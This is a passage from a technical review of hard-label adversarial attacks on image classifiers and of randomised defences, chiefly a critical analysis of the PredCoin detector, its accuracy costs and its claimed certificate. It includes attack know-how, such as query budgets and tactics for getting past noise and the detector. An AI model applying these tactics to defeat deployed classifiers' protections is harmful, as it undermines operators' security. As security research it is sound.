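Repeating a query and taking the majority answer works quickly when flips are rare. At a flip rate of 5%, a majority of three answers is wrong 0.7% of the time and a majority of five about 0.1% of the time. At 40%, a majority of three is still wrong 35% of the time, and reducing the error to 1% takes about 130 repeats. The number of repeats needed again grows roughly in proportion to 1/(1 − 2ε)² as the flip rate ε approaches one half.

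Repeating a query is a sensible way to check one important point, such as the final picture, but a poor way to estimate a direction. At a flip rate of 10%, 300 probes in different directions provide more than twice as much information as 100 probes submitted three times each, because new directions help cancel both the flips and the sideways error, while repeats help cancel only the flips.

Repeating a query helps only if each answer is a new random draw. If the system always returns the same answer to the same picture, the attacker learns nothing by asking again. The direction estimate doesn't depend on repeats, though, because each probe is a different picture.

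### How PopSkipJump performed

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues tested 500 pictures from MNIST on a small network and 500 from CIFAR-10 on a DenseNet-121. They randomised the networks in several ways:

- dropout, which switches off randomly chosen parts of the network on each query
- Gaussian noise added once to each submitted picture
- random cropping, followed by resizing
- drawing the label at random in proportion to the network's probabilities

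On MNIST they also tried plain label flips.

They measured success by the border distance, which is the ℓ2 distance from the original input, along the direction the attack found, to the point where the right and wrong labels are equally likely. Finding that point requires access to the model, and they used this access only for scoring. The measure allows comparison across noise levels, whereas accuracy under attack combines the attack's effect with the clean accuracy already lost to the noise.

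The table shows the median border distance on MNIST with label flips, and the median number of queries in brackets.

| Flip rate | PopSkipJump | HSJA | HSJA, each query three times | Boundary Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.60 (14,270) | 0.61 (12,844) | 0.59 (38,532) | 0.46 (27,560) |
| 5% | 0.63 (17,856) | 2.16 (13,333) | 0.75 (42,009) | 15.58 (27,561) |
| 10% | 0.65 (17,931) | 3.67 (13,108) | 1.32 (40,813) | 15.84 (27,551) |

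When 5% of the model's answers are wrong, the distance between HSJA's adversarial image and the original more than triples. The Boundary Attack's image ends up about as far from the original as pure random noise would be, and the attack still fails when it repeats each query three times. PopSkipJump's distance hardly changes. When 10% of answers are wrong, its distance is half that of HSJA with repeated queries, and it uses less than half as many queries.

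PopSkipJump's query count rose by a factor of 1.25 at a 5% flip rate and 1.26 at 10%. The calculation for ten classes gives 1.1 and 1.3, and the two-class rule gives 1.2 and 1.6. The implementation considers only two possible flip rates, so it can't properly distinguish 5% from 10%, which probably explains why the two measured increases are nearly equal.

Results were similar for the other kinds of noise on both datasets. After 32 rounds, PopSkipJump's median distance was almost the same at every noise level, while small amounts of noise ruined HSJA. When labels were drawn from the network's probabilities, HSJA with repeats needed several orders of magnitude more queries than PopSkipJump to get equally close. Much of this gap came from HSJA's tiny probes, and it shrank dramatically when Simon-Gabriel and colleagues gave HSJA the larger ones. Byun and colleagues' adaptive test of input noise,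 in which HSJA repeated its queries, may therefore have understated the danger if it kept the standard probe size.

The sample-size formula may matter less than its place in the method suggests. In a separate test without noise, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues multiplied HSJA's probes per round by up to five and found that the distance reached after a given total number of queries barely changed. They concluded that HSJA's efficiency does not depend on the exact number of probes. The noisy search and the larger probes are therefore more likely reasons for the method's success.

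They conclude overall that the randomised defences offer "almost no extra robustness" against hard-label attacks. This is true of the distance an attacker can eventually reach, but the defences do increase the number of queries needed. At high noise levels the attack could need a million queries, and they acknowledge that its feasibility depends heavily on the noise. A defender who can limit attackers to 10,000 queries may therefore still benefit.

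The result is also consistent with randomised smoothing. When the defence adds Gaussian noise to the input, the border distance is measured to the decision boundary of the ideal smoothed classifier g, so it can't be shorter than the certified radius.

PopSkipJump also did about as well as white-box attacks in a comparison on 100 MNIST and 50 CIFAR-10 images, even though the white-box attacks could use exact gradients and faced no noise. So on small images, and with enough queries, a hard-label attacker can get close to the nearest adversarial example, whereas the attacks on smoothed ImageNet classifiers probably stopped far from it.

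### A certificate for the attacker

Hong and colleagues deal with random answers differently, by searching for a distribution of altered pictures, most or many of which get a wrong label. Their attack uses mathematics from randomised smoothing.

A smoothing certificate starts from the share of noisy copies that get the right label, and proves that the right label survives any small enough shift. The theorem works just as well for wrong labels. Suppose that a share of at least q of the noisy copies of some altered picture x′ get a wrong label. If the attacker moves x′ by δ, at least a share p of the new noisy copies will still get a wrong label, provided that

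‖δ‖ ≤ σ(Φ⁻¹(q) − Φ⁻¹(p)).

With p at one half, the right-hand side becomes σΦ⁻¹(q), which is the certified radius of Cohen and colleagues. The attack uses the formula to bring the cloud closer to the original picture:

1. Find a starting picture x′ whose noisy copies get wrong labels often enough. One version of the attack uses a binary search from a random picture, and another uses a separate network, trained in advance to extract features from pictures.
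2. Submit 50 noisy copies of x′, count the wrong labels and calculate a lower confidence bound q.
3. Move x′ towards the original by the largest distance the formula allows, steering away from noisy copies that got the right label.
4. Repeat the last two steps until q is close to p, then draw pictures from the final cloud.

For example, if all 50 copies get wrong labels, q is 0.87 at 99.9% confidence. With σ = 0.025 and p = 10%, the attacker can then move x′ by 0.06 and know, without another query, that at least 10% of draws from the new cloud will succeed.

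Random answers don't invalidate this guarantee, because the theorem allows the classifier to be random. The share of wrong labels that the attacker measures already includes the effect of the defence, so the attacker doesn't need to model the defence separately. But the guarantee assumes that the defence keeps behaving the same way, and it covers a random draw from the cloud, not any particular picture in it.

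### Results under output noise

Hong and colleagues tested a defence that adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 to the network's raw scores before choosing the label. They allowed 10,000 queries per picture on CIFAR-10 and 1,000 on ImageNet. On average, the noise cut the success rate of existing hard-label attacks from 84% to 41% on CIFAR-10 and from 60% to 24% on ImageNet. The certifiable attack still succeeded on 93% of pictures on CIFAR-10 and 99% on ImageNet. The success rate of score-based attacks fell much less than that of existing hard-label attacks, from 100% to 91% on CIFAR-10 and from 72% to 62% on ImageNet.

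The next table gives results for a ResNet-18 with 68% clean accuracy on ImageNet. PointWise and SparseEvo are hard-label attacks designed to change the image as little as possible, but they have no fixed distance limit.

| Attack | Accuracy under attack, no noise | Accuracy under attack, output noise | Average queries, output noise | Average ℓ2 distance, output noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HSJA (ℓ∞ version) | 35.6% | 52.7% | 212 | 8.8 |
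| RayS | 4.2% | 43.9% | 243 | 28.1 |
| GeoDA (ℓ∞ version) | 5.1% | 38.6% | 143 | 17.6 |
| PointWise | 0.0% | 55.1% | 969 | 16.0 |
| SparseEvo | 0.0% | 66.7% | 1,000 | 9.1 |
| Certifiable, with feature network | 1.4% | 1.4% | 147 | 13.7 |
| Certifiable, with binary search | 0.0% | 0.0% | 603 | 32.7 |

On CIFAR-10, the certifiable attack used between 276 and 473 queries on average, depending on the network and the version, and its average distance was between 2.9 and 5.2.

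The comparison somewhat favours the certifiable attack, because that attack has no distance limit. The ordinary ℓ2 attacks on CIFAR-10 had to stay within a distance of 5, while the certifiable attack averaged 5.19 on one network. This can't explain the whole difference, since PointWise and SparseEvo have no limit either and the noise still stopped them on most pictures. A more serious gap is that Hong and colleagues didn't test PopSkipJump, a version of HSJA that allows for noise. Their results show how badly noise affects attacks that ignore it, but not whether a certifiable attack is better than PopSkipJump.

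The defence changed clean accuracy by at most 0.2 percentage points on any of the five networks tested on these two datasets. For ordinary pictures, the top two scores are rarely close enough for the noise to swap them. In *ADS-C*, a paper on preventing the copying of models, Ullah and Khojasteh (2026) measured the gap between the two scores on a CIFAR-10 network and found a median of 14.4, with only 2.4% of pictures below 1. At a gap of 1, noise of 0.2 would swap the two labels about once in 5,000 queries.

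Noise added to the input did even less against the certifiable attack. The attacker's noise of 0.025 and the defender's noise of 0.02 combine into noise of 0.032, so the defence only slightly widens the attacker's noise distribution. Across the datasets and networks, the defence reduced the attack's average distance by 4.2% and its queries by 2.1%. It also lowered clean accuracy by up to 5 points on CIFAR-10 and by about 1 point on ImageNet.

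### How much the attacker's guarantee is worth

Hong and colleagues measured the success rates of 93% and 99% in tests where they set p at 10%, so the proof guaranteed only a 10% chance of success per draw. That is enough for an attacker who can test the draws, since 44 draws at 10% each have a 99% chance of including a success, but it is a weak guarantee for an attacker with a single attempt.

Stronger guarantees require much larger changes. With p at 90%, σ at 0.25 and no defence, the attack obtained its guarantee for 91.2% of CIFAR-10 pictures and 99.6% of ImageNet pictures. The average distances were 13.0 and 87.5, more than twice the limits for the ordinary ℓ2 attacks. Most of that distance came from the noise, since the centres of the clouds were only 2.3 and 16.8 from the originals. Fifty copies are too few to support a 90% guarantee, so each vote used 500 or 1,000, and a typical attack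 took at least 7,000 queries.

Hong and colleagues' results also don't support their claim that smoothing can certify at most 12.8% of pictures on CIFAR-10 networks trained with noise at σ = 0.25. They inferred this limit because their attack obtained a 90% guarantee for the other 87.2%. But the centres of their clouds were 11.8 away from the originals on average, and a smoothing certificate at this noise level can't extend beyond a distance of 0.95, even with 100,000 votes. The two guarantees cover different distances, so the 42% that Cohen and colleagues certified at a distance of 0.5 is unaffected.

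An attacker who doesn't need a guarantee can succeed with far fewer queries. Liu and colleagues compared DPAttack with the binary-search version of the certifiable attack on ImageNet, using a ResNet-18 and the same settings. Both attacks succeeded on every picture.

| Defence | Certifiable attack: average queries | DPAttack: average queries | Certifiable attack: ℓ2 distance | DPAttack: ℓ2 distance |
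|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input noise | 603 | 29 | 32.2 | 28.2 |
| Output noise | 603 | 20 | 32.7 | 29.2 |

Liu and colleagues chose the binary-search version because, like DPAttack, it has no feature network. The version with the feature network is a closer rival. In Hong and colleagues' test under output noise, it succeeded on 98% of the pictures with 147 queries, at less than half DPAttack's distance.

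DPAttack makes no allowance for random answers in this comparison. It probably succeeds because its starting direction leads well into a region the model mislabels, where the top two scores are far apart and noise rarely changes the label. Random answers near the boundary mainly hinder an attacker trying to shrink the change, and at a distance of about 29 the attacker has little need to shrink it. Liu and colleagues count one wrong label per picture as a success, so their figures don't show how often the system would mislabel the same picture again.

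## PredCoin: random answers to suspicious queries

A flip rate close to one half can stop even an attacker who allows for random answers, but applying that rate to every query makes the system useless to everyone else. A possible solution is to randomise only the answers to queries that look like part of an attack. *PredCoin* (Guo, Yadlapalli and colleagues, 2021) takes this approach. A small second network checks every query, and if the query looks suspicious, the system randomly returns either its highest-ranked or second-ranked label.

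Guo and colleagues released PredCoin as a preprint in February 2021. They call it "a certifiable defense", on the basis of a proof that coin-toss answers ruin HSJA's estimate of the boundary's direction. They also say it works while "preserving the target model's overall accuracy" and is the first practical and general defence against hard-label attacks.

PredCoin checks each query separately and keeps no record of earlier ones. Defences such as Blacklight need a record because they look for runs of similar queries. Guo and colleagues object to that approach because nobody has shown that ordinary users don't also send similar pictures, and because an attacker can spread the queries over many accounts.

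### Recognising a probe by its scores

For each query, the protected model calculates its confidence scores as usual. The second network, the detector, takes only the three largest scores as input, in descending order. If it flags the query, the user gets the top label or the second label, each with probability 1/2. Otherwise, the user gets the top label.

Three numbers are enough because HSJA sends most of its queries from points very close to the decision boundary, where the top two scores are equal. When such a point is 0.5 away from the original CIFAR-10 image, each standard HSJA probe moves it by less than 0.0002, so the scores hardly change and the top two stay almost equal.

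Suppose a model gives a picture of a cat scores of 97% for cat, 2% for dog and 1% for fox. The detector doesn't flag it, and the answer is "cat" every time. One of HSJA's probes, made from the same picture, might get 49.6% for dog, 49.4% for cat and 1% for fox. The detector flags it, and the answer is "dog" or "cat" with equal chance, so the attacker can't learn from the answer which of the two scores is higher.

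The coin toss matters because always returning the second label for flagged queries would reverse every answer near the boundary, and the attacker could then recover the direction by reversing the average. A fair coin produces a result much like the coin-toss strip around the invented classifier in the first section, except that the strip follows the boundary of a real network.

Near-ties are uncommon among ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures. On the network that Ullah and Khojasteh measured, the top two labels were closer than about 73% to 27% on only 2.4% of pictures. But a picture that looks like both a cat and a dog can still produce a near-tie, and the detector can't distinguish it from a probe.

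### Training the detector

Guo and colleagues first tried a more obvious design, a network trained to detect probes from the picture alone. On CIFAR-10 it was right at most 71% of the time. A probe looks almost exactly like the picture it came from, so the network has little to learn from.

They then tried using the model's scores, an idea from membership inference attacks, which use a model's scores to work out whether a picture was in its training data. This version had a separate small network for each class, with three hidden layers of 64, 64 and 32 units. It was right more than 97.7% of the time and could be trained on a twentieth of the model's original training data. But ImageNet would need 1,000 of these networks, so Guo and colleagues replaced them with a single network that takes the three largest scores as input, without their class labels. They chose three because the top three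 scores usually add up to nearly 100%. The single network did about as well.

The training examples come in two kinds. The ordinary ones are the scores that the model gives to pictures from its own training set. For the suspicious ones, Guo and colleagues ran HSJA's sampling step on the same pictures, took a random probe from each run and recorded its scores. The detector therefore learned only from HSJA, but they tested it on CIFAR-10 against three other attacks as well:

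| Attack | Ordinary pictures flagged | Probes missed |
|---|---|---|
| HSJA | 2.16% | 2.41% |
| Sign-OPT | 2.16% | 2.42% |
| SignFlip | 2.16% | 2.47% |
| Boundary Attack | 2.16% | 8.82% |

The first column is constant because each test used the same ordinary pictures. The miss rate is probably higher for the Boundary Attack because it proposes larger moves, which more often land where one score is clearly the highest. Guo and colleagues expect the higher miss rate to do little harm, since the Boundary Attack uses its queries inefficiently anyway.

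### Setting the threshold

The detector outputs a number between 0 and 1, and the system flags a query if this number reaches a threshold γ. Guo and colleagues varied γ in a test on 100 CIFAR-10 pictures. At a very low threshold, which flags almost every query, clean accuracy fell by at least 10 percentage points and the defence gave almost no protection, with attacks ending at a median ℓ2 distance of at most 0.16. This is probably because the system mislabels many pictures by chance, so the attack finds a wrong label without moving far from the original picture. At a γ of about 0.09, the accuracy loss dropped below 2 points and the attack distance rose sharply. Above 0.3, the distance fell again as the detector missed more probes.

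PredCoin chooses γ for each model by binary search, allowing an accuracy loss of up to 10 points on a separate set of labelled pictures. The published procedure seems to have its two branches swapped. It raises γ whenever the loss is acceptable, which would push γ towards 1 and practically switch the detector off. The intention must be to find the lowest γ that keeps the loss within the limit. Ten points is a large loss to allow for a defence that is supposed to preserve accuracy.

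### How far the attacks had to go

The main tests cover MNIST, CIFAR-10, ImageNet and GTSRB, a set of German traffic sign images in 43 classes. For each attack, Guo and colleagues picked 1,000 test images that the model labelled correctly, spread evenly over the classes, and averaged the results over ten runs. The attacks were untargeted and were allowed 30,000 or 50,000 queries per image, well above the 20,000 that earlier work had found sufficient. The table shows the median ℓ2 distance after 50,000 queries, without and with PredCoin.

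| Dataset | Boundary Attack | Sign-OPT | SignFlip | HSJA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.60 → 4.17 | 1.34 → 7.26 | 2.29 → 3.16 | 1.51 → 2.43 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.132 → 1.119 | 0.102 → 1.523 | 0.134 → 2.398 | 0.094 → 0.431 |
| GTSRB | 0.62 → 2.57 | 0.37 → 4.71 | 0.70 → 5.38 | 0.45 → 1.55 |
| ImageNet | 2.71 → 10.18 | 0.91 → 9.20 | 2.30 → 39.05 | 0.84 → 7.21 |

Every distance increased by a factor of 1.4 to 18. The gains were smallest on MNIST, where the undefended network was already fairly hard to fool.

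An attacker would choose HSJA, which got closest to the original on all four datasets, so the protection on CIFAR-10 is the increase from 0.094 to 0.431, not the much larger one against SignFlip. HSJA was also still improving, with its CIFAR-10 median falling by almost a quarter between 30,000 and 50,000 queries, from 0.564 to 0.431. The Boundary Attack's median fell by a third over the same interval, while Sign-OPT and SignFlip had almost stopped improving.

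HSJA still makes progress because some of its queries get correct answers. The detector misses a few probes, and each binary search begins with queries far enough from the boundary to have one clear top score. The attacker can therefore find roughly where the boundary lies, if not its orientation.

The results for ℓ∞ distance look better. PredCoin raised HSJA's median distance after 50,000 queries from 0.006 to 0.043 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.006 to 0.122 on ImageNet. SignFlip was the best attack on the undefended networks for both datasets, and its median rose from 0.003 to 0.055 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.003 to 0.126 on ImageNet. With the defence on, more than half of the attacks on ImageNet would therefore fail at the usual ℓ∞ limit of 0.05. Guo and colleagues left Sign-OPT out of these tests because it did badly at ℓ∞ distance even without a defence.

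Adding PredCoin to six publicly available ImageNet networks gave similar results. HSJA's median ℓ2 distance rose from about 1 to between 7.5 and 13.9, depending on the network.

None of the attacks tested was designed with the defence in mind. The tests also omit RayS, which doesn't estimate the boundary's direction, so the ℓ∞ results may not carry over to it or its successors.

### What it cost in accuracy

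| Dataset | Accuracy without PredCoin | Loss in percentage points | Mislabelled pictures, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.72% | 0.17 | 0.28% → 0.45% |
| GTSRB | 98.01% | 0.36 | 1.99% → 2.35% |
| CIFAR-10 | 92.41% | 1.16 | 7.59% → 8.75% |
| ImageNet | 73% | 6.31 | 27% → 33% |

The claim that PredCoin preserves accuracy is reasonable for the first three datasets, though errors on MNIST rise by more than half. It doesn't hold on ImageNet, where the model goes from mislabelling about one picture in four to one in three. Guo and colleagues call this loss "acceptable". The loss was nearly the same on the six public networks, between 6.27 and 6.38 points.

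The paper reports the detector's error rates only for CIFAR-10, but the accuracy loss on ImageNet shows that the detector must do much worse there. A coin toss replaces the top label half of the time, so flagging 100 pictures loses at most 50 correct answers on average. A loss of 6.31 points therefore means that the detector flags at least 12.6% of ordinary ImageNet pictures, compared with about 2% on CIFAR-10.

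The real share of ordinary pictures flagged is probably higher, because a coin toss sometimes corrects a mistake. Suppose that among flagged pictures the top label is right 60% of the time and the second label 25% of the time. Choosing between them by coin toss then lowers accuracy on those pictures by 17.5 percentage points on average, so an overall loss of 6.31 points means that the detector flags 36% of all ordinary pictures.

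ImageNet is difficult for this kind of detector because many of its 1,000 classes, such as similar breeds of dog, are hard to tell apart. Even a good network will often give two of these classes nearly equal scores, just as it does for an attacker's probe. The loss of accuracy is also uneven across users. Someone sorting photographs of terriers may get a random answer much of the time, even though the defence rarely affects people whose pictures are easy to classify.

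### Comparison with other defences

Guo and colleagues compared PredCoin with five existing defences. Adversarial training trains the network to resist altered pictures, and TRADES is a variant that penalises the network when a small change to a picture shifts its scores. Defensive distillation trains a new network on the scores of an old one. BitDepth reduces the number of brightness levels in the picture before it reaches the network. Region-based classification labels many random points near the picture and takes the most common label, much like randomised smoothing.

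| Defence | Accuracy loss, CIFAR-10 | Accuracy loss, ImageNet | Running time, CIFAR-10 | Running time, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PredCoin | 1.16 | 6.31 | ×1.2 | ×1.1 |
| Region-based classification | 0 | 0.3 | ×29 | ×447 |
| Defensive distillation | 1.27 | not tested | ×1 | not tested |
| BitDepth | 5.3 | 7.30 | ×1.5 | ×1.5 |
| Adversarial training | 7.75 | not tested | ×1 | not tested |
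| TRADES | 9.37 | not tested | ×1 | not tested |

The PredCoin paper compared how well different defences protect against HSJA and SignFlip on CIFAR-10. PredCoin did best against SignFlip, where it beat every other defence at ℓ2 distance. At ℓ∞ distance, it matched TRADES up to a limit of 0.1 and beat it above that. BitDepth and region-based classification failed against SignFlip at ℓ∞ distance, and BitDepth made the ℓ2 version of the attack more effective.

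Against HSJA, by contrast, TRADES, adversarial training and region-based classification all protected the network better than PredCoin at ℓ2 distance. At ℓ∞ distance, PredCoin did slightly worse than the defences built for white-box attacks when the limit was small, and better only at larger limits. The small limits matter more because large changes are easier to see. HSJA is also the attack that finds the closest adversarial examples under PredCoin, so overall the comparison favours TRADES and adversarial training on protection, and PredCoin on clean accuracy.

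Region-based classification lost no accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 0.3 points on ImageNet, and it resisted the ℓ2 version of HSJA better than PredCoin did. However, it was weak against the ℓ∞ version of SignFlip, and on ImageNet it took almost 450 times as long to run as the undefended network.

PredCoin is also quick to set up, because it works with an already trained network and takes less than 30 minutes to train on one graphics card, whereas adversarial training takes dozens of hours on several. Guo and colleagues also say that adversarial training isn't practical for ImageNet. But Qin and colleagues tested adversarially trained ImageNet networks in the same year, although their clean accuracy was poor.

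An operator can also use PredCoin and TRADES together. On CIFAR-10, the combination protected better than TRADES alone against both attacks and at both distances. It lowered clean accuracy by a further 3.93 points, for a total loss of about 13 points. PredCoin lowers accuracy more here than on an ordinary network, probably because networks trained to resist attacks tend to be less confident, so more ordinary pictures produce near-ties.

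The comparison doesn't include the even simpler defence of adding a little noise to every query. With 50,000 queries on CIFAR-10, HSJA found adversarial examples within an ℓ2 distance of 1 for more than half of the pictures under PredCoin, compared with 29% in Byun and colleagues' test of input noise. On ImageNet, PredCoin lowered accuracy about ten times as much as that noise did. The two teams used different pictures, and different networks on CIFAR-10, so this is only a rough comparison, but it gives no sign that the detector improves on plain noise against HSJA.

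### Publication and later work

dblp, an online bibliography of computer science, lists PredCoin only as a preprint, though it lists other papers by Guo from 2021 and 2022 as conference publications. No later version has come to light, and neither has any independent test of the defence. The evidence for PredCoin therefore comes entirely from the people who designed it.

*The Adaptive Arms Race* (Tsingenopoulos, Rimmer and colleagues, 2023) is the nearest thing to an outside test of PredCoin. It doesn't cite PredCoin, but it studies a defence that also answers suspicious queries with the model's second choice of label. This defence doesn't toss a coin, however, and it recognises suspicious queries by their similarity to earlier ones. A separate network turns each query into a list of 64 numbers, so that similar pictures get similar lists. The system flags a query if its list lies within a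 certain radius of the list for the last query it flagged. It ignores accounts and addresses, so an attacker gains nothing by using many of them.

Tsingenopoulos and colleagues tested this defence with targeted attacks of up to 5,000 queries, and counted an attack as successful if it ended within an ℓ2 distance of 3. In some tests, they used reinforcement learning (learning by trial and reward) to adjust the attack's settings, the defence's radius or both. The table shows the results for HSJA on CIFAR-10.

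| HSJA | Defence | Average distance | Success | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| standard | none | 0.41 | 100% | 91.69% |
| standard | fixed radius | 10.33 | 7% | 91.68% |
| learns its settings | fixed radius | 2.12 | 85% | 91.69% |
| standard | learns its radius | 15.56 | 0% | 91.50% |
| learns its settings | learns its radius (attacker's best case) | 7.55 | 23% | 91.55% |

With a fixed radius, the defence works well until the attacker adjusts to it. In the third row, the attacker changed only the length and number of HSJA's probes and the size of the step that follows, and the success rate rose from 7% to 85%. PredCoin's detector is also fixed after training, and its main test results correspond to the second row of this table.

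The results are more encouraging for the general idea of giving false answers to suspicious queries. Doing so lowered clean accuracy by at most about 0.3 points on this network, compared with PredCoin's 1.16 points on CIFAR-10. Half of the queries in these tests came from ordinary users, and Tsingenopoulos and colleagues found a slightly larger loss when no attack was under way. They didn't test ImageNet, where PredCoin performed worst.

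The smaller loss of accuracy probably comes from the memory of earlier queries. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues argue that a defence without memory can't be perfect, because an attacker and an ordinary user may submit the same picture, and the defence has to treat them alike. PredCoin's detector has even less information, since it can't distinguish two pictures with the same top three scores. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues tried to train their own defence against HSJA on the model's scores and internal activations, but it learned nothing useful, so they switched to comparing recent queries. Their task was harder than Guo and colleagues' in one respect, because they added noise to the ordinary pictures so that the noise in an attacker's queries would not stand out.

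## Whether PredCoin's argument is a certificate

PredCoin's test results support it as an empirical defence. The claim that it is "certifiable" rests on a separate argument about how a coin toss affects HSJA's estimate of the boundary's direction. Guo and colleagues say this argument gives "certificated robustness" against attacks such as HSJA, the Boundary Attack and Sign-OPT.

### The argument

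HSJA's estimate works because the parts of its random directions that point across the boundary add up, while the rest cancel. Let |β₁| be the size of the part across the boundary for one direction u, and let q be the probability that a probe lands in the narrow belt where the boundary's curvature can mislead the attack. The expected estimate then satisfies

cos(angle to the true direction) ≥ 1 − ½ · (3q / E[|β₁|])².

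PredCoin is meant to destroy the term E[|β₁|]. Suppose the detector flags every probe, so that a coin toss decides each answer. The attacker then sees the true answer φ half of the time and its opposite, −φ, the other half. The expected contribution of a direction u is

½ · φu + ½ · (−φ)u = 0,

and the expected estimate is therefore zero.

Guo and colleagues justify this step "intuitively, and through empirical observations", but the line above proves it for a fair coin. They then conclude that the cosine is only known to be at least −1, which is true of any two directions. That conclusion removes HSJA's guarantee of a good estimate but doesn't show that the estimate is bad, whereas the zero above does.

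The result is stronger than the paper claims. On either side of the boundary between "cat" and "dog", the top two labels are the same and only their order differs. Choosing between them with a fair coin gives the same mixture of answers on both sides, so no attack can use those answers to tell which side a query is on, however many it collects. This is consistent with PopSkipJump's sample-size formula, which gives an infinite number of probes at a flip rate of one half. Adding noise to every query never hides the side completely, because each answer is still slightly more likely to be true than false.

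PredCoin's argument depends on the detector flagging every probe, and it covers only HSJA's direction estimate. HSJA also runs binary searches and tries different step sizes, often at points far from the boundary. Guo and colleagues note that PredCoin disturbs these steps too, but they call the steps less essential and prove nothing about them. They extend the argument to other attacks by analogy. This is reasonable for Sign-OPT, which also estimates a direction from answers near the boundary. The Boundary Attack doesn't calculate an average, and they say only, in a footnote, that its random moves have the same goal. For SignFlip, which uses an evolutionary algorithm, they rely entirely on tests.

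### Probes that the detector misses

On CIFAR-10, the detector missed 2.41% of HSJA's probes and 8.82% of the Boundary Attack's, and missed probes get true answers. If the detector misses a random share m of the probes, the coin-toss answers to the rest cancel on average, so the expected estimate still points in the right direction but is m times its usual length.

Guo and colleagues don't calculate how much this helps the attacker, but it follows from the formula from Simon-Gabriel and colleagues. The overall flip rate is (1 − m)/2, so the factor 1 − 2ε in the formula equals m, and the number of probes needed is multiplied by 1/m². The attacker therefore needs about 1,700 times as many probes at a miss rate of 2.41% and 130 times as many at 8.82%.

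By this calculation, an attacker would need about 170,000 probes to match the accuracy of HSJA's first 100 without the defence. That is more than three times the largest query limit in PredCoin's tests, which was 50,000. Using all 50,000 queries on one estimate would give a direction about 86 degrees from the true one, compared with about 82 degrees from 100 true answers. So if the misses are random, PredCoin would greatly increase the number of queries needed for the estimate but would not make it impossible.

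However, the misses are probably not random. The detector misses a probe when one score is clearly the highest, which is more likely if the probe has moved far across the boundary. Those probes also give the most information about the boundary's direction. The second row of the next table shows the extreme case, in which the detector misses exactly the probes that move furthest across.

In the third row, the misses are random again, but the attacker repeats each probe until two answers disagree or ten agree. A flagged probe produces two different answers after three queries on average, and the attacker discards it. Nearly all the remaining probes are ones the detector missed.

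| Calculated increase in queries for the direction estimate | 2.41% missed | 8.82% missed |
|---|---|---|
| Random misses | 1,700 times | 130 times |
| Detector misses the probes that move furthest across | 160 times | 18 times |
| Random misses, attacker discards flagged probes | 140 times | 40 times |

None of these figures is a test result, and the second column is only a rough guide to the Boundary Attack, which doesn't average its answers.

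The detector's misses may also cluster. Standard HSJA probes hardly change the scores, so the detector will usually flag all the probes around one point or none. We can't tell from the published miss rates whether this happens, because Guo and colleagues took only one random probe from each run of HSJA's sampling step. If misses do cluster, the estimate is worthless at about 40 of every 41 boundary points and works normally at the other. The attacker would then do best to leave any point where repeated answers disagree and try another, instead of sending thousands of probes from the same point.

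### The bound on lost accuracy

The claim that PredCoin preserves accuracy also comes with a formula. According to Guo and colleagues, the expected loss of accuracy is at most

(1 − s)/2,

where s is the accuracy with which the detector tells ordinary pictures from probes. They put s at 97% or more, which would limit the loss to 1.5 percentage points.

The formula is correct only if s is defined more narrowly, as the share of ordinary pictures that the detector leaves unflagged, because a missed probe doesn't affect ordinary users. The detector's overall accuracy also depends on the attack used in the test. It was 97.7% with HSJA's probes and 94.5% with the Boundary Attack's, although the ordinary pictures, and so the harm to them, were the same both times.

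With the narrower meaning, the formula roughly fits CIFAR-10. The detector flagged 2.16% of ordinary pictures, which limits the expected loss of accuracy to 1.08 points, but the measured loss was 1.16. The excess suggests that the finished system used a slightly different threshold and flagged at least 2.3%.

On ImageNet, the loss was 6.31 points, more than four times the supposed limit. By the calculation in the previous section, the detector must have flagged at least 12.6% of ordinary pictures, so s was at most 87.4%. The formula only converts a measured rate of false alarms into a limit on the loss, so it can't show in advance that PredCoin will preserve accuracy on a new dataset.

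### Wrong labels still exist, and some move closer

Jung and Szyller (2026), in *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries*, recognise a certified claim by whether a single counterexample would refute it. An empirical claim, such as 90% accuracy under a certain attack, can still hold when individual inputs fail, because the figure already allows for some failures.

PredCoin's proof doesn't give a certified distance for any image, so no adversarial example could refute it. The defence also leaves the underlying network unchanged. If the network mislabels an adversarial example with a clear top score, the detector doesn't flag it, and the system returns the wrong label every time.

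PredCoin changes which pictures near the boundary get wrong labels. The flagged pictures form a band on both sides of the boundary. Pictures in the band used to get a wrong label every time if they were on the wrong side and never if they were on the correct side, but now they all get a wrong label half of the time.

The coin-toss strip has the same effect in the invented classifier from the first section. The distance to the nearest input that can get a wrong label falls from 2.4 to 2.1, while the distance to the nearest input that always gets one rises from 2.4 to 2.7. PredCoin therefore helps against an attacker who needs the same wrong label every time, but makes things worse against one who needs it only once. Nobody has proved how wide the strip is in a real network, so the extra distance against the first attacker isn't a certificate either.

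Some ordinary pictures are already inside the band. The minimum of 12.6% for ImageNet counts only pictures that the network labels correctly, since accuracy falls only when a correct label changes. At least 17% of the pictures that the network gets right therefore receive a wrong label from PredCoin half of the time. Each of these pictures, even unaltered, is an adversarial example at level 1/2 under the definition that Maho and colleagues proposed for random classifiers.

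Other attacks don't need the information that PredCoin hides. In *Contract And Conquer*, Chistyakova and Pautov (2026) start with 10,000 pictures that the attacker already has, select about 300 close to the target picture, and query the model for their labels. They then train a surrogate on those labels and use their full access to the surrogate to find a picture within the permitted distance that it mislabels. If the real model labels that picture correctly, they add it to the training set, narrow the search region and try again.

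Chistyakova and Pautov prove that, under assumptions about the surrogate, their surrogate attack finds an adversarial example within a fixed number of rounds. They also report that it beats leading black-box attacks on ImageNet. The attack never estimates a direction at the boundary, so PredCoin's argument about HSJA doesn't cover it. Most of its early queries are ordinary pictures, which PredCoin's detector mostly doesn't flag. It hasn't been tested against PredCoin, though, and random labels on flagged pictures could make the surrogate less accurate. Guo and colleagues had excluded surrogate attacks as impractical, citing studies from 2016 and 2017.

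### Trying to get past the detector

Guo and colleagues tested two attacks designed with PredCoin in mind on CIFAR-10, each in an HSJA-based and a SignFlip-based version. The first assumes the attacker knows everything about the detector, including its weights. For each random direction, the attacker looks for the smallest step at which the detector no longer flags the probe.

Such a step existed for only about 6% of directions, averaged over 1,000 boundary points. The modified attack did much worse than the original in most settings, but not for SignFlip at ℓ2 distance. Guo and colleagues explain that the attacker has too few usable probes, and that the larger steps needed to avoid detection make the estimate less accurate.

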